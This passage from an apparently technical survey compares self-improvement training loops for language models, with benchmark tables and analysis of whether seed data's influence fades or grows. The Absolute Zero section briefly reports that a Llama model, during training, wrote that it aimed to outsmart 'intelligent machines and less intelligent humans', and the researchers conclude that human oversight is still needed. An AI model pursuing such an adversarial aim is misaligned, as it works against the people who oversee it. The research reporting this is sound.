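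These losses are the backtranslation losses with generated text replacing one half of each seed pair. During the cycle, the text a model learns to produce always comes from the collection, so a bad generated answer can be a confusing input but never a target. The final training set, however, also includes the generated answers. An optional filter drops the 5% of pairs whose original half the models reconstruct worst.

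The table gives average scores on four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 47.13 before training. The seeded methods used 5%, 10% or 20% of the correct pairs, and the table shows the best results.

| Text collection | Best seeded backtranslation | Cycle-Instruct, filtered | Trained on all correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 50.84 | 54.17 | 54.99 |
| Dolly | 48.03 | 51.00 | 53.45 |
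| Open Assistant | 50.75 | 51.98 | 51.69 |
| WikiHow | 49.63 | 51.07 | 50.97 |

Cycle-Instruct beat the seeded method in all four comparisons, but the comparisons favored it more than they appear to. Alpaca-GPT4 and Dolly are finished instruction datasets from which the researchers deleted one half of each pair. The loop had to write the missing halves, but it started with thousands of good instructions. For the raw text, GPT-4o mini wrote the "correct" pairs, so the seeded models were trained on machine-generated labels. As described, those models also had no selection step, and Li and colleagues had found that training on unselected pairs brought no improvement.

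WikiHow is the fairest test of the four because it consists of ordinary articles, and the advantage there was 1.4 points. Only 5,178 of its 40,000 fragments contained a question mark. The rule might find hardly any questions in a collection of stories or reports, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### Judging pairs with a known order

Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to decide which of a model's evaluations to keep. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) instead ranks responses by how they were generated. Llama-3-70B-Instruct writes two responses to an instruction, using prompts designed to make one of them worse. If the instruction asks how to store bread, for example, the worse response might be a fluent answer about baking it. The same model then judges the pair and explains its verdict. A program can mark the verdict right or wrong by checking whether it favors the response that was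 meant to be better. The model trains on this data, and the improved judge produces the verdicts for the next round.

The judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, or 88.7% when it took a majority vote over several verdicts. Training the same starting model on 10,000 human annotations from the HelpSteer2 dataset gave 85.6%. This comparison is more direct than Cycle-Instruct's because the baseline used real human labels.

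The method can be used on tasks without checkable answers, since a prompt can ask for a worse poem as well as a worse calculation. It requires a model that can already write a good response and recognise it most of the time, which Llama-3-70B-Instruct had learned to do in Meta's post-training. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) warns that repeated rounds may amplify the initial model's biases. The designed pairs also leave out many of the cases where a developer would most want human opinion, such as two good answers that differ in tone or caution. RewardBench may not expose this weakness, because its pairs also have a known better answer.

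### Tasks that a program can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write programming tasks and solve them, using a Python interpreter to check both. Every task comes from a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns 3 into 7. The model may have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that makes the program produce 7. In a third type of task, the model receives several inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program, which the interpreter tests on further inputs.

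The interpreter also checks the proposed tasks. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice. The model then attempts each task several times, and its reward for proposing the task depends on its success rate $s$:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward is 0.875 for a task that the model solves once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times, so it is highest for the hardest tasks the model can still solve. The researchers supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say that the loop can start without it.

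Their best model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests, ahead of 48.6 for ORZ, the best rival of that size trained on curated problems. But the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Matching the starting models gives a more mixed result:

| Starting model | Before training | Absolute Zero | Best rival trained on curated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
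| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 (AceCoder, 22,000 examples) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 (ORZ, 57,000 examples) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 (SimpleRL) |

The seedless method clearly beat its rival only when it started from the model specialised in code. In that comparison, the rival had trained only on coding data, but half of the score came from mathematics. The seedless method fell slightly short when it started from the two general models. That is still remarkable for a loop that began with one trivial program, and it suggests that the curated problems added one or two points.

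The interpreter replaces the human answer key, and persuasive reasoning cannot change its output, but it cannot replace human judgement of an essay or a piece of advice. Pretraining and the designers, who chose the three task types and wrote the prompts, supplied the rest of what human seed examples would otherwise provide. The gains grew with the size of the coding model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Training the model to propose better tasks had a smaller effect. Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.8 when trained to both propose and solve tasks, and 45.4 when trained only to solve them.

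The loop also rewarded only correct answers. During training, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues report several worrying passages from this model and conclude that the method still needs human oversight.

### Tasks checked by a vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the interpreter as well. (This is not the team that trained reward models on 15% of the labels.) One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes mathematical problems. Another copy, the Solver, answers each problem ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger earns

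$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. Six matching answers out of ten earn 0.8, and ten out of ten earn nothing. The Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver trains on those for which between three and seven answers matched.

R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests from 42.57 to 49.93, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 48.64 to 53.72. Absolute Zero raised the same models to 46.42 and 52.68. When an untrained copy of the base model replaced R-Zero's trained Challenger in writing the problems, the scores still reached 45.01 and 52.10, so about two thirds of the larger model's improvement came from practising on problems the base model could already write.

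When the majority vote is wrong, the Solver learns the wrong answer. VentureBeat reports that 79% of the labels were correct in the first round and that accuracy dropped as the problems became harder. In a longer run, the 4B model's score peaked at 49.07 after three rounds and fell to 46.52 in the fourth, while a 0.6B model peaked after the first. Voting also requires short answers that can match exactly, whereas ten good replies to a request for advice would probably all differ. This is one reason Huang and colleagues limited their work to mathematics.

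### Back to a little human data

Several of the same researchers later added human examples back. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced R-Few, which adds 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 question-answer pairs mined from the web. Even the smaller set is not far below the 3,200 seed pairs used in instruction backtranslation.

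The Challenger's prompt contains zero to five of the human examples, drawn at random, much as in Self-Instruct. The Solver trains on both the human examples and the generated questions, with extra weight on the human ones, and concentrates on questions it gets right 30% to 70% of the time. The scores below are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
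|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero (no human examples) | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE (no human questions, but human documents) | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner (all 232,000) | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the data, R-Few beat R-Zero by 2.5 and 3.0 points. This gain cannot be attributed to the human examples alone, because R-Few also gave the Challenger a warm-up stage and changed how the Solver's questions were chosen. On the 8B model, removing either change lowered the mathematics score by 1.9 points, compared with R-Few's total lead over R-Zero of about 3.4 points in mathematics. Yu and colleagues did not report a run that kept these changes and removed only the human data.

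The comparison between 1% and 5% better isolates the effect of the human data. Using five times as many examples added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. More than half of the smaller model's gain and about two fifths of the larger model's came from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 difficult science questions, so the true benefit could be smaller.

SPICE's Challenger writes questions about passages from a large collection of documents and takes the answers from the passages. SPICE did better than R-Few on the 4B model and worse on the 8B model, although its scores come from its developers' own report, not a rerun. Unlabelled human text may therefore keep a training loop stable about as well as a few thousand human questions.

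R-Zero and R-Few differ more clearly in drift. In R-Zero, the variety of word pairs in the generated questions fell from 35 to below 20 on the researchers' scale within 50 training steps. It recovered only as the questions became extremely long, and longer texts contain more different word pairs whatever their content. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. The questions became harder in both methods, but Yu and colleagues attribute the increase in difficulty in R-Zero mainly to length.

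Human examples also let the researchers steer what the model learned, whereas a checker can verify answers but does not determine which questions are worth asking. When the researchers drew the examples from a single field, the model usually improved most in that field. Examples from mathematics helped most widely.

### Seedless loops in 2026

Newer work shows that a loop can limit drift without human examples. *R-Diverse* (2026) changes R-Zero to keep its questions varied. In its experiments, the 4B model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6 in mathematics, while ordinary R-Zero fell from 49.1 in the third round to 42.9 in the fifth. Other seedless methods include *J-Zero* (2026), which adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver, and *G-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to open-ended generation.

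Other projects replace the seed with an outside source. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses search results. It trains models to answer questions with a search engine, using no human-written training questions or annotated answers. *π-Play* (2026) adds a teacher model to a similar loop and outperforms Dr. Zero after every round, but its gains level off after the second, and one of its three models gets slightly worse in the third.

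The overview *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study that explains this mixed record by two conditions. A loop needs control over what enters the training set and a reward tied to something outside the model, and it collapses by default if either condition fails. Human seeds can help meet both conditions, but so can a filter and an interpreter.

### Dispensable or only hidden

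Every loop described as using "zero data" still depends on the human input that went into its starting model, but so does a seeded loop that starts from the same model. The self-taught judge and the judge trained on HelpSteer2 both inherited Meta's post-training, so that post-training cannot account for the difference between them. If human examples still supplied something essential at that stage, the judge trained on 10,000 of them should have performed better. On this view, a developer today can leave out the seed because earlier training has already supplied the human input.

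Such comparisons measure only the value of additional human examples to a model that has already learned from many. They cannot show what would happen without the earlier ones. Magpie would have no requests to collect if nobody had trained a chat model, and the self-taught judge would have no competent judge to start from. Absolute Zero and R-Zero start from base models, so they depend on pretraining text. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is even partly right, these loops draw out abilities that the models learned from human writing.

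*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes pretraining text too. It starts with two models whose parameters are random. A generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a learner is trained to predict the bytes they output. The generator gets a higher reward when a program's output would push the learner's parameters in the direction they have recently been moving, a sign that the output extends something learnable. Rewarding difficulty alone would fail, since a program can make its output unpredictable by inserting random bytes.

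The learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images and music as computation increased, although none of its training data came from people. It improved much more slowly when the programs were drawn from a fixed distribution. Human data influenced training only through settings such as the learning rate, which Cowsik and colleagues chose using prediction error on web text and DNA. They suggest that the learner picks up general patterns, such as copying and recursion, rather than the particular facts and symbols of any one dataset. A model trained this way cannot learn what a polite refusal is or what "summarise" means, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

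The comparisons are most conclusive for mathematics and code, where a capable base model can start improving without human-written problems, and adding such problems has usually raised scores by a few points. For open-ended requests, a useful experiment would be to train a base model with and without a few thousand human pairs, with no help from a chat model in either case, and have people compare the answers. Cycle-Instruct's run on WikiHow comes closest, but GPT-4o mini supplied the pairs for the comparison model, and the main scores came from benchmarks with fixed answers.

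## How long the influence of the seed lasts

R-Few puts human examples into its prompts throughout training, but some loops use their seeds only once. The training process can reuse the seeds in every round, keep them as a fixed target, or drop them after the start, in which case they influence later rounds only through the model's weights.

| Method | How the seeds reach later rounds |
|---|---|
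| Self-Instruct | Seed tasks fill six of the eight example slots in every prompt |
| Instruction backtranslation | Seed pairs make up 3,200 of the 45,021 final training examples (7%), and a model trained only on seeds writes the instructions for the rest |
| Self-rewarding training | Seed responses and rankings survive only in the weights, but seed instructions still guide the writing of new ones |
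| SPIN | A demonstration is the preferred response in every pair |

In self-rewarding training, the seeds have influence through both training and prompts. Yuan and colleagues trained only M1 on the seeds, but the separate model that wrote new instructions saw six seed instructions and two generated ones in each prompt, the same mixture as in Self-Instruct. The volunteers' choice of topics therefore kept its full influence in every round, while their judgement of answers was passed on only through a model that kept changing. After many rounds, such a model could still be training on the volunteers' topics but judging answers by different standards from theirs.

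### Fading and amplification

In a loop that drops its seeds, each new model depends only on the previous model and the training procedure. If two such loops start from different seeds and each round halves the difference between their models, 12.5% of the original difference remains after three rounds and about 0.1% after ten. The difference can shrink this way only if the update moves all models towards the same point.

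SPIN's idealised update halves a difference between starting models in this way when $\lambda$ is 2, but the models converge on the seed demonstrations themselves. The influence of the seed set therefore grows until the model matches it.

An update can also strengthen whatever the model already favours. Let $p_t$ be the probability that a model answers a certain question with a bulleted list instead of plain prose, and suppose that each round changes it to

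$$p_{t+1}=\frac{p_t^2}{p_t^2+(1-p_t)^2}$$

If one seed set leaves the model at 0.55, the next four rounds raise it to 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96. If another seed set leaves it at 0.45, the same rule lowers it to 0.40, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.04. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 92, although the loop never uses either seed set again.

The same rule can also make a difference disappear. Models that start at 0.55 and 0.60 reach 0.96 and 0.998 after four rounds, which makes them almost indistinguishable. Under this kind of update, the seed set has a lasting effect because it determines which of two habits becomes dominant, but how strongly the seeds favoured that habit soon stops mattering.

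### Chains of learners

Cognitive scientists have studied a similar question in people through iterated learning, in which each learner studies examples that the previous learner produced and then produces examples for the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds on a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the learners' prior, their expectations before they see any data. It also cites an experiment in which people learned relationships between two quantities from one another. Whatever data the chain started with, the participants settled on a rising straight line within one to four generations.

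A small example shows how the influence of the starting data fades. Suppose a language follows either rule A or rule B, and every learner begins by giving A a probability of 0.8. Each learner hears one sentence from the previous speaker, which fits that speaker's rule 90% of the time, then picks a rule at random using the probabilities given by Bayes' theorem. The third learner uses A with a probability of 0.83 if the first speaker used A, and 0.68 if the first speaker used B. The difference has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 15, and both probabilities are approaching 0.8.

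In a chain where each learner teaches the next, learners keep their teacher's rule for longer if they hear more sentences. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that a slight, steady increase in the length of training can keep the chain from losing the language it started with, provided the set of possible languages is discrete rather than continuous.

Each learner in this theory is new and has the same prior, so the chain has no long-term memory. Self-rewarding training does, because each round continues from the previous round's weights. The result therefore applies more naturally to loops that return to the base model in each round. For those, the prior corresponds roughly to the base model's habits from pretraining, so convergence would undo what the model had learned from the seeds. Guo and colleagues also describe a proof that repeated self-training strengthens a model's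 prior biases in every round, if the model learns from examples roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes. In this account, the seeds lose influence because those biases grow stronger.

Real language models may not do either exactly. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Repeated training can instead lead to model collapse, in which models gradually forget improbable events and lose the distribution they originally learned.

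### Sharpening what a model already favours

A more general version of the amplification argument comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, a different team from those behind R-Zero and the reward models trained on 15% of the labels. They begin with the observation that a model cannot create information it does not already have by training on its own output. It can, however, move probability towards the responses that it rates highly, which they call sharpening. If $\pi$ is the current model, $r$ its own reward for a response and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for changing, the best new model is

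$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(y\mid x)/\beta\big)$$

In the simplest case, the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives the response, so the new probability is proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, each probability is squared and rescaled. For two responses, this is the same rule that raised 0.55 to 0.96.

Sharpening is useful when the responses a model favours are also the better ones. Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions to mathematics problems than to its incorrect ones. They also found, across seven models and six tasks, that sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one often worked better than the usual method of choosing the most likely token at each step. There is no reason to expect the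 same link between probability and quality in matters of taste, such as whether to use bullets or prose, so sharpening could reinforce an accidental feature of the seed set as easily as a good one.

A separate judge changes the outcome. If the judge's scores stayed fixed, applying the formula $t$ times to a starting model $\pi_0$ would give

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(t\,r(y\mid x)/\beta\big)$$

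The judge's scores count in every round, while the starting model's preference counts only once. Suppose the judge scores one of two responses a point higher and $\beta$ is 1. Two models that start by giving that response probabilities of 0.20 and 0.60 reach 0.93 and 0.99 after four rounds. In such a loop, influence would shift from the seeds that taught the model how to answer to those that taught it how to judge. Self-rewarding training is less predictable because the judge changes along with the answers.

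### What the guarantee for self-rewarding covers

Fu and colleagues proved that a self-rewarding loop's dependence on its starting model shrinks exponentially, which might seem to settle the question in favour of fading. Their bound on the failure rate after $T$ rounds, each with $n$ new examples, is on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}$$

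Failure again means that the model isn't confident enough in its most probable response, but the threshold is now $1-\delta$ instead of one half. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the loop gives its most probable response to any instruction, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most probable response and the second most probable. The starting model's lack of confidence, $\kappa_0$, appears only in the second term. With 10,000 examples per round and $c$ at 0.01, each further round divides that term by about 3.3. The proof also assumes that training can reach the ideal updated model.

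In the theorem, the starting model's uncertainty fades but its preferences remain. The reward is again the logarithm of the model's own probability, so the exact update raises every probability to a power greater than 1 and keeps the responses in the same order. If two models start with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 for the same one of two answers, they become confident in opposite answers, and both count as successes.

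The bound also cannot fall by more than half, however long the loop runs, even though one of its two terms shrinks exponentially. Because $c$ covers the starting model as well as the later ones, $\kappa_0$ cannot be larger than $1/c$, so the shrinking term is never larger than the one that remains. Leaving the starting model out of $c$ would remove this limit, but would require assuming that the first round had already made the model confident.

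### Two starting texts over ten generations

Guo and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether the seed's influence fades. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. Five runs began with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of existing text, and five began with 50,000 artificial passages from a grammar with no irregular forms.

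The researchers measured compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similarly structured meanings also have similar grammatical forms. In runs that began with natural text, the score peaked at 0.47 within three generations and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In runs that began with the regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The gap between the two was 0.07 at their peaks and 0.02 at the end.

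This result fits the argument that the seed's influence fades, but only as measured by compositionality. Texts with the same compositionality can still differ in subject, vocabulary and tone. The scores may also have converged partly because the text in both sets of runs was losing structure. Training restarted from a fresh base model in every generation, which also favours fading, and the starting texts were ordinary passages rather than instructions with responses.

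Selection during the loop preserved the structure. Compositionality held up when the researchers kept the 70% of passages that a larger model rated best on question answering, consistency and summarisation, but not when they kept a random 70%.

### A judge trained once on human rankings

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes four rounds of training without new human data. Before the first round, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the judging examples of Yuan and colleagues, which were based on human rankings. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 instructions and scored every response eleven times. It then learned from preference pairs, with a rule that favoured shorter responses when scores were close.

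The baseline is self-rewarding training with this length rule. Meta-Rewarding adds preference pairs made from the model's own judgments. The model compares two of its judgments of the same response, picks the one it rates as more accurate, and is trained to judge more like that. The first two rounds included these pairs, and the last two trained only the model's answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the rankings of Open Assistant's volunteers, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

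| | After seed stage | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, self-rewarding | 63.20% | 63.04% | 64.14% | 60.23% | 61.48% |
| Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding | 63.20% | 57.73% | 66.64% | 63.35% | 62.96% |
| Win rate, self-rewarding | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |

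Both judges ended within two points of where they had started, but this is weak evidence that the human rankings had a lasting effect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already agreed with people on 62.81% of pairs before it saw any of the rankings, and the seed stage added only 0.4 points, so there was almost no seed influence on this measure to lose. In the first self-rewarding experiment, by contrast, the judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and it kept rising slightly afterwards.

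The test contains 580 responses to 190 instructions, which probably make around 600 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. The drop to 57.73% and the recovery in the next round are too large to be chance, but most of the other changes could be. The researchers suggest that the gain in the second round faded because the model's responses had drifted away from the kind people write. On 170 pairs of responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 51.5% to 53.0% with the baseline and to 57.4% with Meta-Rewarding, but this smaller test is even noisier.

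When the model compared two verdicts, it preferred the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% of the time in the second. The squaring rule would have raised that share from 63.0% to only about 74%. After two rounds, the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7, which left it less room to distinguish good responses from better ones. This is clear evidence that a loop can amplify a preference, but it does not show that the preference came from the seeds.

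The baseline's win rate rose by 4.5 points in the third round and by 0.6 in the fourth. Other settings of the length rule gave final win rates between 34.7% and 35.8%, so the setting probably did not cause the plateau. Yuan and colleagues had expected self-rewarding to level off at some point. A plateau does not show how much seed influence remains, since a model can stop improving whether or not it still has the seeds' habits.

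### How quickly a seed's preferences change

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward that makes the seeds' influence easier to trace. It first fine-tunes versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 with about 7 billion parameters on about 3,400 seed examples from Open Assistant. Models of this size judge poorly when prompted for a score, so the loop uses DPO's implicit reward instead. This reward compares the current model with the model from before the seed stage, so in the first round it measures exactly how far the seeds raised the probability of a response. In theory, training on these rewards amplifies the seeds' influence, because it pushes the model further in whatever direction the seeds had already moved it.

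Ordinary self-rewarding training did not preserve the seeds' preferences. After one round, the Llama-3 model ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the seed-trained model 39% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. It chose the same best and worst of five responses in 3% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Agreement between the next two models was 46%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar instability in Mistral-7B, whose judge contradicted many of the judgments it had just been trained on.

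CREAM uses this agreement as a measure of confidence. If $C$ is the average share of pairs that the current and previous models put in the same order, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{best over worst})+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{worst over best})$$

When $C$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO. When $C$ is 0.5, the loss is lowest if the model treats the two responses as equally good.

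With this change, the model after the first round ranked 73% of pairs in the same order as the seed-trained model, and the next model matched its predecessor on 92%. If both figures held for the same responses, at least 65% of pairs would have kept the seed-trained model's order through both rounds. The influence of the same seeds can therefore disappear almost at once or largely persist, depending on the update. Agreement between models is better evidence of the seed's influence than a benchmark score, although the order of a few responses is only a small part of what a model learns from seeds.

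The next table gives average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and school mathematics.

| Model and method | After seed stage | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama-2, self-rewarding | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |

Llama-2's score fell because of the labels it gave itself, not because it couldn't learn. When an external reward model labelled the pairs instead, with help from the correct answers to the training questions, Llama-2's score rose to 59.35.

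CREAM's better results may come partly from softening every label, not only from staying close to the seeds. Wang and colleagues tested a version with a fixed value of $C$, which does not compare models. It scored 49.95 with Llama-2, achieving most of CREAM's improvement, and 81.29 with Llama-3. Softer labels seem to have been enough for Llama-2, the weaker model, while Llama-3 also benefited from the comparison.

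### When a loop runs out of contrast

A loop can also stall because its preferred and rejected responses become too alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and used GPT-4o mini to score both responses in each pair. The average gap between the scores shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two responses also grew more similar, and the paper proves that the DPO gradient vanishes as those representations converge. The model then stops changing, so whatever influence the seeds still have remains.

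The remedy uses the seed-trained model again in every round. For each instruction, that model and the current model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all fourteen. If the lowest-scoring response came from the seed-trained model, it becomes the rejected one. This trains the current model away from the responses of a fixed model trained on the seeds, whereas SPIN trains the model toward the seeds themselves.

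After four rounds, this change alone raised the length-corrected win rate from 8.73% to 25.73%, compared with 19.92% for ordinary self-rewarding. The full method also trains a temporary "future" version of the model to write better preferred responses, and it reached 27.94% in two rounds. These figures don't measure how much the seeds influenced the final model. The seeds were also only partly human, because the researchers drew the demonstrations from a mixture of Open Assistant and UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o to write the judging examples.

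Two loops in the same experiment gained little or nothing. Fine-tuning on the responses the model scored highest raised the win rate to 9.58% in the second round, but it fell to 6.63% by the fourth. SPIN's win rate ranged from 4.97% to 8.93%, at best close to the starting score. SPIN trained the model to imitate the same kind of text it had already learned from, so there may have been little left to imitate.

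A training loop can lose variety or accuracy in later rounds even when no single cause is obvious. R-Zero's questions became less varied, and one of Zhu and colleagues' ordinary self-rewarding runs collapsed. Neither result separates fading human influence from general deterioration, and R-Zero had no human examples whose influence could fade.

### Comparing runs from different seeds

Two experiments varied the seeds and then ran the same loop, and in both the difference between the models grew. When Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples, their model fell further behind the one trained with them in the second round. Kim, Lee and colleagues used small samples of preference labels as seeds. Their model trained on about 6,000 labels was 3.5 points ahead of the one trained on about 500 before the self-labelled rounds and 8.2 points ahead after them.

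The later rounds of the second experiment used the same instructions for every seed, so the gap did not widen simply because the smaller seed supplied fewer tasks. But both experiments compared a larger or fuller seed with a smaller one, and a better judge can be expected to gain more from each round. They do not show whether models trained from two equally good seeds that reflect different preferences would become more or less alike. Two rounds are also too few to rule out later convergence.

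A suitable test would start with two seed sets that have the same instructions and equally accurate answers but differ in a known habit of style. For example, the responses might state the conclusion first in one set and last in the other. The human rankings for each set could favour that set's style. The base model, number of rounds and training settings would stay the same, and new instructions would come from a fixed list so that the seeds could not influence later rounds through the prompts.

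After each round, the researchers would measure the difference $D$ between pairs of models, for instance by how differently they rate the probability of a fixed collection of responses. Models trained on the same seeds also drift apart by chance, so each seed set would need several runs. The effect of the seeds after round $t$ is then

$$E_t=\bar D_t(\text{different seeds})-\bar D_t(\text{same seeds})$$

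where $\bar D_t$ is the average difference over all pairs of runs of that kind. If $E_t$ shrinks towards zero, the seeds' influence is fading. If it grows, the loop is amplifying it. The share of responses that begin with the conclusion would show whether the planted habit itself had survived, since two models can remain different after both have lost it.

A win rate could not replace these measurements, because the two models might score equally well for opposite reasons. A second version of the test could put seed instructions back into the prompts, as Yuan and colleagues did, to measure how much this adds to the seed's influence.

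Five runs for each of two seed sets would be feasible with a 7-billion-parameter model. SPIN's four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 processors, so ten runs of that length would take about 15 days on the same machine.
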